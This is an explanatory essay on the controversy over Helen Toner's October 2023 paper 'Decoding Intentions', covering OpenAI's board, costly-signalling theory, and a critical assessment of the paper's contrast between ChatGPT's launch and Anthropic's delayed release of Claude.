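# The dispute over Helen Toner's October 2023 paper comparing OpenAI and Anthropic

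## OpenAI's board in October 2023 and Helen Toner's place on it

In October 2023 Helen Toner sat on the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and studied AI policy at Georgetown University. That month she and two colleagues published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with a competitor, Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a fellow director, objected to the paper, and directors discussed removing Toner from the board. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman. Within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave, it agreed to take him back, and Toner gave up her seat.

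People still disagree about how much the paper had to do with Sam Altman's dismissal and whether a director should publish criticism of the organisation she oversees. Both questions depend partly on what kind of board this was and why a policy researcher sat on it.

### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is still to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or surpass people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. By March 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power. They knew of no legal form that would let them raise that much and still put the mission first, so they devised one, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company.

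Investors and employees would share in the profits up to a limit, which OpenAI set at 100 times the investment for the first investors. Everything beyond the limit would belong to the nonprofit. Investors and employees also signed agreements accepting that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, a short published statement of principles, came ahead of their financial stake, even if that meant losing all of it. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company at one time, and those directors could not vote on questions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

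By 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Fortune's (2023) day-by-day account of Altman's dismissal, but the investment gave it no control over the board. In a separate article that week, Fortune (2023) reported that the directors answered to no shareholders, and quoted the Charter: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put the interests of the party one serves first. (The law frames a charity director's duties more narrowly, usually as care, loyalty and fidelity to the charity's mission.) Because humanity cannot vote directors out, the board judged for itself whether OpenAI was serving its mission, unless a state attorney general stepped in. If the directors lost confidence in the chief executive, they could dismiss him without asking any investor.

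The mission also affected how OpenAI was supposed to regard its competitors. In the 2019 post, the company repeated a promise from its Charter to merge with an organisation that shared its values, with reduced payouts to investors or none, if that would avoid a race in which safety suffered. An OpenAI director who spoke well of a competitor could point to this promise, while a director of an ordinary software company would have no such text to cite. However, the promise does not cover what directors may publish.

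OpenAI changed this structure in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors and can replace them. But the company now has its own board, with nearly the same members, whereas in 2023 the nonprofit's board was the only one that mattered. The company's investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on their earnings.

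### Six directors and three empty seats

Six people sat on the nonprofit board in October 2023:

| Director | Position | On the board since |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | 2015 |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI, chairman of the board | 2017 or earlier |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | 2017 or earlier |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | April 2018 |
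| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | November 2018 |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at a Georgetown research centre | September 2021 |

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and worked there. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were the independent directors, who were not employees and held no equity in the company.

The day after Altman's dismissal, Loeber worked out most of these dates from tax filings and archived web pages in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, but found no record of when McCauley had joined. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported the month in its coverage of *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders, in which jurors watched parts of McCauley's recorded deposition.

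At the end of 2022 the board had nine members. Bloomberg Law, in *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023), counted three departures by mid-July. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, announced in March that he was stepping down to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, since he was involved in a competing AI company. But Semafor, in *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023), reported from unnamed sources that Altman had asked him to leave and was adamant about it. If that is right, Altman had got one director off the board over ties to a competitor months before he objected to Toner's paper.

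Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink and the mother of four of his children, also left in March. Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, reports that she joined in 2020, as she testified at the trial, and stepped down after Musk started his own AI company, xAI. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman from Texas, left to run for president. The Hill puts his exit in June, when he declared his candidacy, while Bloomberg Law reported it on 13 July.

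The remaining directors filled none of the three seats. Loeber wondered whether they had deadlocked over candidates, and newspapers reported within days that they had. Employees, who had held three of nine seats, now held three of six. In its statement on the day of the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) described the majority of the board as independent. That was true of the four directors left by then, but not of the six in October. If Toner had left in October without being replaced, the three employees would have outnumbered the two remaining independent directors.

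Loeber thought the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had still been on the board. This was an outsider's guess, made before anyone had explained the board's reasons. It is hard to dispute, though, that each seat counted for more on a board of six than it had a year earlier.

### Toner's route to the board

Toner is Australian and has a first degree in chemical engineering. She began working on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that Holden Karnofsky and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz set up, where she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI strategy. She spent nine months of 2018 in Beijing, learning Chinese and researching AI and defence. In January 2019 she became director of strategy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and she held a senior post there throughout her time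 on OpenAI's board.

Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky had taken a seat on OpenAI's board. In 2021, while his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic, he resigned, citing a potential conflict of interest. Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had picked Toner to succeed him. Press profiles of Toner soon reported that Karnofsky had invited her to join the board.

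OpenAI (2021) announced Toner's appointment on 8 September 2021. Brockman praised her "deep thinking around the long-term risks and effects of AI", and Altman called her understanding of the global AI landscape, "with an emphasis on safety", critical to OpenAI's mission. When it appointed Hurd that May, OpenAI (2021) had written that its goal required expertise in public policy as well as technology.

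The September announcement also highlighted a paper Toner had co-written for CSET, in which she called for better ways of testing AI models and for companies and countries to share information about accidents. OpenAI therefore recruited her partly because of the kind of work that caused the dispute two years later. Everyone on the board knew that her paid job was to write about the industry OpenAI led.

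Toner's background drew suspicion after Altman's departure. Loeber saw "a hint of corporate conflict" in the links between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. Loeber also objected in the essay that Toner and McCauley both sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that received Open Philanthropy funding, and thought this made their votes predictable.

The links are real but loose. Toner had moved from Open Philanthropy to CSET about two years before Anthropic existed. A reader who replied to Loeber added that the agreement giving Open Philanthropy a board seat had lasted only three years and had long since expired, so Karnofsky could suggest a successor but not impose one. However, CSET started with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. None of this shows that Toner favoured Anthropic, but it does explain why colleagues who disliked her paper might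 have suspected it.

### CSET and its readers

CSET is part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service, which trains diplomats and other officials. Its *2023 Annual Report* (2023) describes the centre's job as giving decision-makers data-driven analysis of what new technologies mean for security. The centre studies the talent, data and computing power behind AI, its military uses and, more recently, biotechnology. The page *Our Research* describes this work as "nonpartisan analysis" for "the policy community", which in practice means officials, legislators' staff and other researchers rather than investors or chatbot users.

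Toner wrote *Decoding Intentions* with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. The paper is about how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable, and it argues that it helps if they would lose something by breaking them. The summary that CSET published with the paper does not name OpenAI. It lists three case studies: military AI, governments' efforts to promote "democratic AI", and private companies' release of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The passages that upset Altman are in the case study on companies.

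In its newsletter of 26 October, CSET (2023) gave the paper one line, fourth in a list of six new reports, and did not indicate that a director of OpenAI had written about OpenAI. Toner's name is also on the next report in the list, about managing the risks of the most advanced AI systems, and on a shorter piece about regulating them.

### Anthropic, ChatGPT and Claude

Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees. They presented it as a company devoted to AI safety. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released its own chatbot, Claude, in March 2023. The paper compares these two launches.

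OpenAI and Anthropic remained close enough in outlook that OpenAI's directors reportedly approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a merger in the days after they dismissed Altman, but he turned them down.

### From the paper to Altman's return

All the dates below are in 2023.

- October, no later than the 26th: CSET publishes *Decoding Intentions*.
- The following weeks: Altman objects to the paper, and directors discuss removing Toner from the board.
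- 16 November: Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley sign a joint document, as The Verge (2026) reported during the trial. Altman is at a summit of chief executives in San Francisco that day, according to O'Brien (2023) of the Associated Press.
- 17 November: The board announces that Altman is leaving because he was "not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors. It makes Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and takes the chairmanship from Brockman, who resigns from the company within hours.
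- 19 November: The board appoints Emmett Shear, formerly of the video-streaming company Twitch, as chief executive in place of Murati.
- 20 November: In a letter, 745 of about 770 employees threaten to leave unless the board resigns. Sutskever signs it.
- 21–22 November: The board and Altman agree that he will return as chief executive, without a seat on the board.
- 29 November: Altman formally resumes the job, as reported by Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, chairs the new board, as OpenAI (2023) announced, and sits on it with the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only director who stays. Toner (2023) announces her resignation on Twitter the same evening, American time.

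## What the paper argues about costly signals

*Decoding Intentions* is mostly about governments. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner start from the problem that officials often cannot check what a rival country or an AI company intends to do with a powerful system, and others cannot easily check what the officials intend. In the executive summary, which CSET published with the paper, they ask how policymakers can "credibly reveal and assess intentions" in AI. Governments therefore have to make their own promises believable and judge how far to trust other people's promises.

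*Decoding Intentions* warns of miscalculation as governments and companies compete to deploy increasingly capable AI systems. A government that misreads a rival's plans may escalate a conflict that neither side wanted. Companies make miscalculation harder to avoid, because they lead much of the innovation and their interests may differ from those of the country where they are based.

*Decoding Intentions* proposes costly signals as a remedy. A costly signal is a statement or action that would cause the sender political, reputational or financial harm if it failed to keep the promise or threat behind it. Outsiders learn little when a company merely announces that it takes safety seriously, because a careless company would announce the same thing.

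*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which came out five months before Imbrie, Daniels and Toner's paper, also applies this idea to AI developers. It treats companies, their employees, governments, universities and think tanks as one system, in which signals from each affect how the others behave.

### Where the idea comes from

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, traces the theory to a 1973 economics paper in which Michael Spence treated education as a signal to employers. Spence assumed that education did not make people more productive. Employers could still learn something from a degree, as long as getting one was less costly for able people than for others. If the cost were the same for everyone, either everyone or no one would get a degree, and employers could learn nothing from it.

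Scholars of war and diplomacy faced a similar puzzle. A state has reason to threaten war on an ally's behalf whether or not it would really fight, so why should anyone believe the threat? According to Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, the economist Thomas Schelling proposed in the 1950s that a state can make its commitments more credible by tying its own hands.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can signal their intentions. Leaders tie their hands when they commit themselves in front of an audience that will punish them for backing down. They sink costs when they pay at once for something like mobilising troops. Fearon pointed out that a pure sunk cost doesn't change how attractive fighting is relative to giving in, so it can change only what the other side believes. A public commitment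 also affects the leader's own choice, because it makes retreat more painful.

Quek noticed that Fearon's two methods differ in when the sender bears the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Combining these two distinctions gives four types of signal, but scholars had named only two of them.

| | Price is the same whatever the sender does later | Price depends on what the sender does later |
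| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender pays now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| Sender pays later | Installment costs | Tying hands |

Quek's example of installment costs is an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost, while guarding and staffing it for decades is an installment cost. Quek's example of reducible costs comes from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Such preparations cost money immediately but make a war less costly if it comes, so a state that expects to fight gets some of its money back. Khrushchev saw the report shortly before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement. He also saw reports that American forces had gone on higher alert and that the United States was about to invade, so nobody can say how much the hospital report influenced him.

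Quek also tested whether people find these signals convincing. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults, recruited online, read about a country that threatens war unless its neighbour withdraws from a disputed territory. Each participant read about one kind of signal, at a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and then rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out its threat. The average ratings were:

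| Kind of signal | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Only reducible costs made the threat more believable when the cost was low. For the other three kinds, ratings fell slightly between no cost and low cost, though the drop was small enough that it could be due to chance. Quek thinks this fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender was unwilling to bear the cost of a stronger one. Installment costs, the category in which Imbrie, Daniels and Toner put Anthropic's delay of Claude, were the least effective. Even at the highest cost, participants did not find the threat significantly more credible than one that cost nothing.

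These differences between the four kinds deserve some caution. In the "no cost" column, only the wording differs between rows, yet the ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is larger than the gain in rating from a high cost for every kind except reducible costs. The participants were also judging threats of war between imaginary countries, which is very different from judging whether an AI company will test its products.

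### The four kinds applied to AI

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner adopt Quek's four categories and give examples from AI for each.

The paper's examples of tying hands are a government's AI policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies, and public commitments to test and evaluate AI models. A company that promises to test a model and then skips the test damages its reputation if people find out and care, but they may not. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use the same four categories to ask how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. A company's customers may be just as forgiving if the broken promise gets them a better chatbot sooner.

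Sunk costs include licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms and large investments in facilities for testing AI systems. A government that has built such a facility cannot get the money back if it changes its mind. It must also keep paying staff, so the facility involves installment costs too. Quek argues that most real signals combine several kinds of cost.

The paper's examples of installment costs are sustained verification of AI systems and accounting tools that track how data centres use AI chips. The sender has to keep bearing these costs, and outsiders have to guess whether it will. Quek points out that a sender that could stop may also need to tie its hands by publicly promising to continue.

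Reducible costs are the hardest to picture. The paper's examples are investments in more interpretable models (ones whose inner workings people can examine), commitments to help develop AI investment standards, and alternative design principles for AI systems. Presumably a developer that spends extra on an interpretable model can recover some of the expense later, for instance because faults cost less to find, but only if it uses the model as carefully as it promised. Patell and Guest give a clearer example, in which a state places assets in escrow with a third party and gets them back only if it keeps its word.

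Signals also serve a different purpose when the theory is applied to AI instead of war. Fearon was writing about threats, and in his model a state ties its hands by making it costly to back down from a fight. Most promises about AI are assurances that the sender will hold back, so Patell and Guest had to redefine tying hands as making it more costly to attack.

### When a delay is informative

Suppose two companies have each finished a chatbot. One is careful and the other is careless, and outsiders cannot tell which is which. Each can release its chatbot now or wait six months. Waiting would cost either company $100 million in lost sales.

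The careful company would spend the six months finding and fixing faults, and it values the harm it would avoid at $60 million. Waiting therefore costs it only $40 million on balance. The careless company would not look for faults and does not care about them, so waiting costs it the full $100 million. A government, hoping to reward care, offers a contract to any company that waits. The result depends on how much the contract is worth:

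| Value of the contract | Careful company's gain from waiting | Careless company's gain from waiting | Who waits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $30 million | −$10 million | −$70 million | Neither |
| $70 million | +$30 million | −$30 million | Only the careful one |
| $120 million | +$80 million | +$20 million | Both |

Officials can tell which company is careful only if the contract is worth between $40 million and $100 million. Above that range, the careless company can also wait to release, appear careful, and still make a profit. Below it, both companies release immediately, but officials would be wrong to conclude that both are careless, because the careful one would have waited for a slightly larger reward.

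The delay is informative because it would cost the careful company $40 million and the careless one $100 million, which meets Spence's condition again. If the careless company also saved $60 million by waiting, their costs would be equal, and any contract would persuade both companies to wait or neither. Lost sales, however large, are therefore evidence of care only if there is reason to think that a careless company would have found the same delay more expensive or the reward less attractive.

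Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs and installment costs are poor ways for a state to show restraint if AI might give it overwhelming power over its rivals. An aggressive state may well gain more from being trusted than a restrained one does, because trust gives it time to become strong enough to attack. It would then accept any such cost that a restrained state would accept.

The same thing can happen with the two companies. If officials inspect a company less once they trust it, that trust might be worth $130 million to the careless company but only $30 million to the careful one. The careless company would then wait and come out $30 million ahead, while the careful company would release at once. Officials who treated the delay as a sign of care would pick the wrong company. Patell and Guest have much higher stakes in mind than a contract, and the gap between the two rewards would usually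 be smaller for companies. But a careless company has more to fear from inspections, so there probably is a gap.

Tying hands works differently. Suppose the government awards a $70 million contract up front in return for a public promise to wait. The careless company can take the money and release its chatbot anyway. If breaking the promise costs it $50 million in reputation, it ends up $20 million ahead, so its promise is worthless. If breaking the promise costs $80 million, it loses $10 million by cheating or $30 million by waiting, so it will not make the promise. The careful company promises, waits and gains $30 million in either case.

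Only a company that breaks its public promise pays the penalty. Raising that penalty from $50 million to $80 million therefore deters careless companies without costing careful ones anything, whereas a longer delay takes sales away from honest companies too. But the penalty exists only if the public is watching and cares.

### Three case studies, two of them about states

The paper has three case studies. One covers what the major powers have signalled about military AI and autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Another covers what the United States government has signalled about "democratic AI", meaning AI whose design and use reflect commitments to human rights, civil liberties, data protection and privacy. Only the third, on language models, is about companies, so OpenAI appears in one part of a paper that is otherwise about states.

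The proportions are similar in CSET's one-page *Summary of Decoding Intentions*. Two of its six lessons mention the private sector, and none of the six names a company. One is that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments, or from companies in other countries. The other is that signals can be powerful when governments and companies back up each other's words and actions.

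The paper covers companies because a government trying to judge how fast or how safely AI will advance needs to know which companies' assurances it can rely on. The case study on companies is also a harder test of the theory than the other two. A state signalling to a rival has a fairly clear audience, but a company releasing a product signals to customers, investors, regulators and competitors at once, and a delay that reassures a regulator may alarm an investor.

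Imbrie, Daniels and Toner want governments to make costly signals part of a wider strategy, and to consider whether, how and through which channels to reveal an AI capability. They also recommend including costly signals in tabletop exercises, in which officials act out a crisis on paper, with both allies and competitor nations. The exercises are meant to show, before a real crisis, whether the other side understands a signal as its sender meant it. Neither the executive summary nor the one-page version advises AI companies on when to release their products.

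Daniels continued to write for the same readers after the upheaval at OpenAI. On 15 December, less than a month after Altman's return, he published an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about President Biden's executive order on AI and the need for clear signals in government policy (CSET, *Costly signaling*, 2023).

### How signals go wrong

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner devote much of their summary to how signals fail. Some turn out to be costlier than the sender planned. When the United States promotes democratic AI, it shows its commitment to certain values, but it may fall out with partners who do not share them, and it invites accusations of hypocrisy if its own conduct falls short. The risk of looking hypocritical also makes the commitment believable. It becomes a problem when a government has not considered whether it is willing to accept that risk.

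Officials may also misinterpret a signal because they know too little about the technology, and a sender that gives several signals at once may contradict itself. According to *In the Eye of the Beholder*, a study of how governments read their adversaries, political leaders often interpret signals through their own theories and expectations. They sometimes ignore costly signals and give more attention to less costly but more vivid information, while intelligence agencies concentrate on counting the adversary's weapons.

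That is awkward for the theory, which assumes that receivers notice a signal's cost and work out which senders would have accepted it. In the example of the two chatbots, the officials could set the right reward only if they knew that waiting cost one company $40 million and the other $100 million. Real officials would have to estimate both figures, partly from what the companies told them.

*Decoding Intentions* also warns that a sender who reveals more in order to be believed may have to give up some privacy or security. It still says governments need signals, noisy as they are. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline to send each other messages, and the paper says the United States benefited from it. But it adds that far more actors send signals now than during the Cold War, which leaves more room for misunderstanding.

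Finally, people can send signals without meaning to. A company may launch a product for purely commercial reasons, but its competitors may still infer how much risk it is willing to take. The paper criticizes ChatGPT's release largely on this basis. The same reasoning applies to the paper itself, because Toner was a director of OpenAI. Readers could take her published views on OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign of what the board thought, even if she meant them only as research.

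## What the paper said about ChatGPT and Claude, and whether it holds

The case study on companies looks at how two developers tried to show that they took safety seriously. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published a "system card" describing the model's risks and the company's tests for them. Anthropic delayed releasing Claude. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner chose these examples because they thought both companies were "going beyond public statements to signal their commitment to develop AI responsibly". They discuss ChatGPT mainly to explain why OpenAI's effort had little effect.

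### The passage on OpenAI

Toner and her co-authors thought the GPT-4 system card was "well received among researchers" who wanted to understand the model's risks, but "less successful as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety". They attributed this to other things the company had done, above all "the blockbuster release of ChatGPT four months earlier".

*Decoding Intentions* is fairly mild about the ChatGPT launch itself. It accepts that OpenAI intended ChatGPT as a "relatively inconspicuous" research preview, and notes that OpenAI's customers were already using GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. The paper says this is presumably why OpenAI saw no need for the kind of detailed safety testing it later did on GPT-4.

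Toner and her co-authors criticized the effect of ChatGPT's release on other companies. They wrote that one major effect was to "spark a sense of urgency inside major tech companies", and that competitors tried to "accelerate or circumvent internal safety and ethics review processes". Google, for example, created a "green lane" to release products faster. They found the result "strikingly similar to the race-to-the-bottom dynamics" that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid, in which each company cuts back on safety to keep up with the others.

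Toner and her co-authors also list criticisms of OpenAI over copyright, the working conditions of its data labellers, and "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safety limits. They call all this a "muddled overall picture", in which actions that OpenAI never meant as signals drowned out the signal it intended to send.

### The passage on Anthropic

The passage on Anthropic is much more favorable. It describes the company's deliberate decision not to turn the technology into a product "in order to avoid stoking the flames of AI hype". *Decoding Intentions* argues that by waiting until another company had released something similar, Anthropic showed that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur", and that giving up possible revenue made its commitment to safety more credible. According to the paper, Anthropic's motive was "not to recoup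 those losses by gaining a wider market share" but to promote better norms in the industry.

That is a strange claim to find in a paper about inferring motives from costs. Here the paper simply asserts the motive.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner also judge the two companies by different standards. They accept that OpenAI had modest intentions for ChatGPT but criticise it for the consequences, and they praise Anthropic for its intentions although its delay did not prevent the rush. Anthropic's decision would have looked well meant but ineffective if they had judged it by its consequences, and OpenAI's launch would have looked careless at worst if they had judged it by its intentions.

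CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, described the comparison more cautiously in an interview with Axios (2023), ten days after Altman's dismissal. Murdick said that some companies' signals had gone well, that CSET was unsure about others, and that "the jury is still out". Murdick also counted it as a costly signal from OpenAI that Altman had often reassured governments by pointing out that the board could fire him.

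### Toner's seat on the board

CSET's summary of the paper does not mention that one of its authors was a director of OpenAI. An official who read only the summary, or the single line in CSET's newsletter, would have missed any disclosure elsewhere in the paper.

OpenAI had, however, announced Toner's board seat two years earlier, in an announcement that also mentioned her job at CSET. Readers who knew about OpenAI would have known she was on its board, but the paper was for people who worked on foreign policy and security, many of whom would not.

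Readers would want to know that Toner sat on OpenAI's board because a director may be biased for or against the company and may be drawing on inside information. The paper shows little sign of inside information. The press had reported the urgency at Google and Meta in January 2023, and the other criticisms of ChatGPT were also public.

### Whether there was a Claude to release

Anthropic did have a working chatbot before ChatGPT. Perrigo wrote in his TIME profile *Inside Anthropic* that the company finished training Claude in the summer of 2022. Dario Amodei had never seen a chatbot as powerful. He decided not to release it and had his staff continue safety tests. ChatGPT came out about three months later.

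Amodei has given the same account. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said Anthropic delayed its first Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety properties and of whether it wanted "to be the ones to kind of kick off a race". NDTV reported that on an Indian podcast in February 2026 he again gave fear of an arms race as the reason, and called Anthropic's lead at the time a "one-time overhang".

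These accounts are consistent with each other and with the timeline. But they come from Anthropic, mostly from Amodei, and all date from after the paper, when the delay was already a well-known part of the company's story. Memos from 2022 would be better evidence.

OpenAI also had an unreleased model that summer. According to its system card, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI then spent months testing it.

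| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2022 | Finishes training GPT-4 | Finishes training Claude |
| November 2022 | Releases ChatGPT, which runs on the older GPT-3.5 | Continues testing Claude |
| March 2023 | Releases GPT-4 with its system card | Releases Claude |

OpenAI also held back GPT-4 for half a year after training it, so if such a delay is evidence of care, it counts for OpenAI too. The difference is that OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime. The GPT-4 system card also supports the paper's case against OpenAI. The company had asked forecasters how to avoid speeding up the AI race, and they thought that waiting another six months would help, but OpenAI released GPT-4 without the extra delay.

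The dates also raise a problem for the paper's account of Anthropic. The paper says Anthropic waited until another company released a similar product, but Claude came out more than three months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Fear of starting a race can explain the months before ChatGPT, but by December the race had started. About half the delay must have had some other cause, such as further testing or the ordinary work of turning the model into a product.

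### Other reasons to wait

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic had about 50 employees and was a year old. Claude was its first product. Amodei told Fortune that when the company started, "we didn't have any idea about how we would make money, or when". Without a plan for making money, Anthropic's leaders would not have felt they were giving up very much by waiting to release Claude.

Anthropic might also have struggled to run a popular chatbot. Two months after its launch, ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day, according to a February 2023 press report that the programmer Simon Willison summarised on his blog. Anthropic would have needed far more computing power and staff to serve even a small fraction of those users. Amodei gives safety and the fear of a race as his reasons for waiting, not a shortage of computers. But a company that lacked the means to launch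 at scale would have waited whether or not it was careful.

Amodei has since called the decision "very commercially expensive", as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), and in hindsight it surely was. But the delay shows how much Anthropic cared about safety only if Anthropic knew at the time what it was giving up, and even OpenAI did not foresee how popular a chatbot would be. According to a press account that Willison (2023) quoted, some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. Perrigo does write that Amodei knew a release could bring Anthropic fame and fortune, but I would guess that he saw only a chance of a large success and did not know how much Anthropic would lose by waiting.

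An unfinished product is harder to treat as a rival explanation, because finishing a chatbot and making it safe are largely the same work. When Amodei says Anthropic was unsure of Claude's safety properties, he is also saying Claude was not ready. A careless company would also have wanted to fix the worst faults, if only to avoid embarrassment, though it would probably have stopped sooner.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude is evidence that it was cautious, but weaker evidence than the paper suggests. Nobody has shown that a less careful company of the same size, with the same model, would have launched before November 2022.

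### What ChatGPT set off

The claim about other companies has better evidence. In January 2023 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) carried a report in which six current and former Google and Meta employees described growing pressure to move faster because of the attention ChatGPT was getting. Meta's staff had shared memos urging the company to speed up its AI approval process. Google had issued a "code red" about launching AI products and proposed the "green lane" to shorten its reviews.

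This supports the word "accelerate" in the paper, and the employees blamed ChatGPT directly. The evidence for "circumvent" is thinner. Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'* cites an unnamed former high-level Google employee, who said that reviewers had judged Google's chatbot Bard (later renamed Gemini) unsafe and alleged that a manager edited their responses before passing them to Google's leaders. This is one person's allegation, but if true, it is exactly the kind of circumvention the paper referred to.

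The release of ChatGPT determined when the race began and who started it, but a race would probably have happened later without it. Google had helped to invent the technology, and Amodei said on the podcast that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models".

OpenAI's reasons for launching ChatGPT complicate the contrast with Anthropic. Willison, summarising the February 2023 report, wrote that OpenAI released it mainly "to avoid being upstaged by other companies", but he did not name those companies. Later reporting gives Anthropic a central role. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) opens with the judgement that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies.

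If OpenAI hurried because it expected Anthropic to launch a chatbot, then Claude helped start the race even though Anthropic was holding it back. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner treat the delay as something that could only calm the industry, and they do not consider this possibility in the passage on Claude. The evidence for it is suggestive but not conclusive, because OpenAI may have feared being upstaged by Google rather than Anthropic.

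OpenAI expected 100,000 users at most, so it was not knowingly setting off a race, which lessens its blame. But according to Willison's quoted account, the launch was so quiet that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice it. Those safety staff could not have warned anyone about its effects.

### What kind of signal the delay was

The paper says that Anthropic used "installment costs, or fixed costs that cannot be offset over time". This does not match CSET's own summary, in which the sender pays "in the future instead of the present". Sunk costs cannot be offset either, and installment costs differ from them only in being paid in the future, which Quek's definition includes and the paper's omits.

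The same action can also change categories over time. Quek notes that a state announcing a new nuclear base signals with an installment cost, because it has yet to pay for the construction. Once it builds the base, that cost is sunk.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a six-month delay cost Anthropic $10 million in sales each month. Announcing the delay at the start would have been an installment signal, because the full $60 million loss was still to come. By March 2023 Anthropic had already lost all $60 million, so for anyone who learned about the delay after that, including the paper's readers, it was a sunk cost.

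Anthropic does not appear to have announced the delay in Claude's release when it began. An announcement alone would have been a weak signal, because the company could have released Claude at any time.

Some of the losses from Anthropic's delay were still to come in March 2023. Waiting had given ChatGPT time to become the better-known name, and years later Fortune still noted that Claude had less brand recognition. If the delay kept costing Anthropic $2 million a month after Claude came out, the company could no longer avoid those losses by changing its mind. The paper's phrase "potential future revenue losses" may refer to them.

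Part of Anthropic's losses could arguably also be called a reducible cost, meaning one that the sender can offset by keeping its promise. A reputation for caution may attract customers, employees and investors, which would let Anthropic recover some of its losses as long as it stayed cautious. Perrigo's profile describes the company as betting that safety can be a winning strategy. "Decoding Intentions" rules out this category on the grounds that Anthropic was not trying to recoup its losses, but the category depends on whether the sender can offset the cost, not on whether it hoped to.

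Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude is best described as a sunk cost, plus some lasting losses that count as installments. The label makes little difference to whether the delay was informative, since that depends on whether a careless company would also have waited. It does affect what readers should expect next, because an installment suggests a continuing commitment, whereas a sunk cost is evidence about the company at the time of the delay.

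Patell and Guest describe a related difficulty, which they call the type shift problem. Models of signalling usually assume that the sender's character stays the same, but the people in charge and their aims can change. Anthropic was a start-up with 50 employees when it held Claude back in 2022, so its behaviour then is limited evidence about what it would do once it had far more money at stake.

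### Withheld models in 2026

Anthropic held back another model in April 2026. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model until then, and announced that it would not release the model to the public. The model was so good at cyberattacks that Anthropic thought a broad release would be irresponsible. Instead, it gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes these partners as a fixed set of critical infrastructure companies, which could use Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

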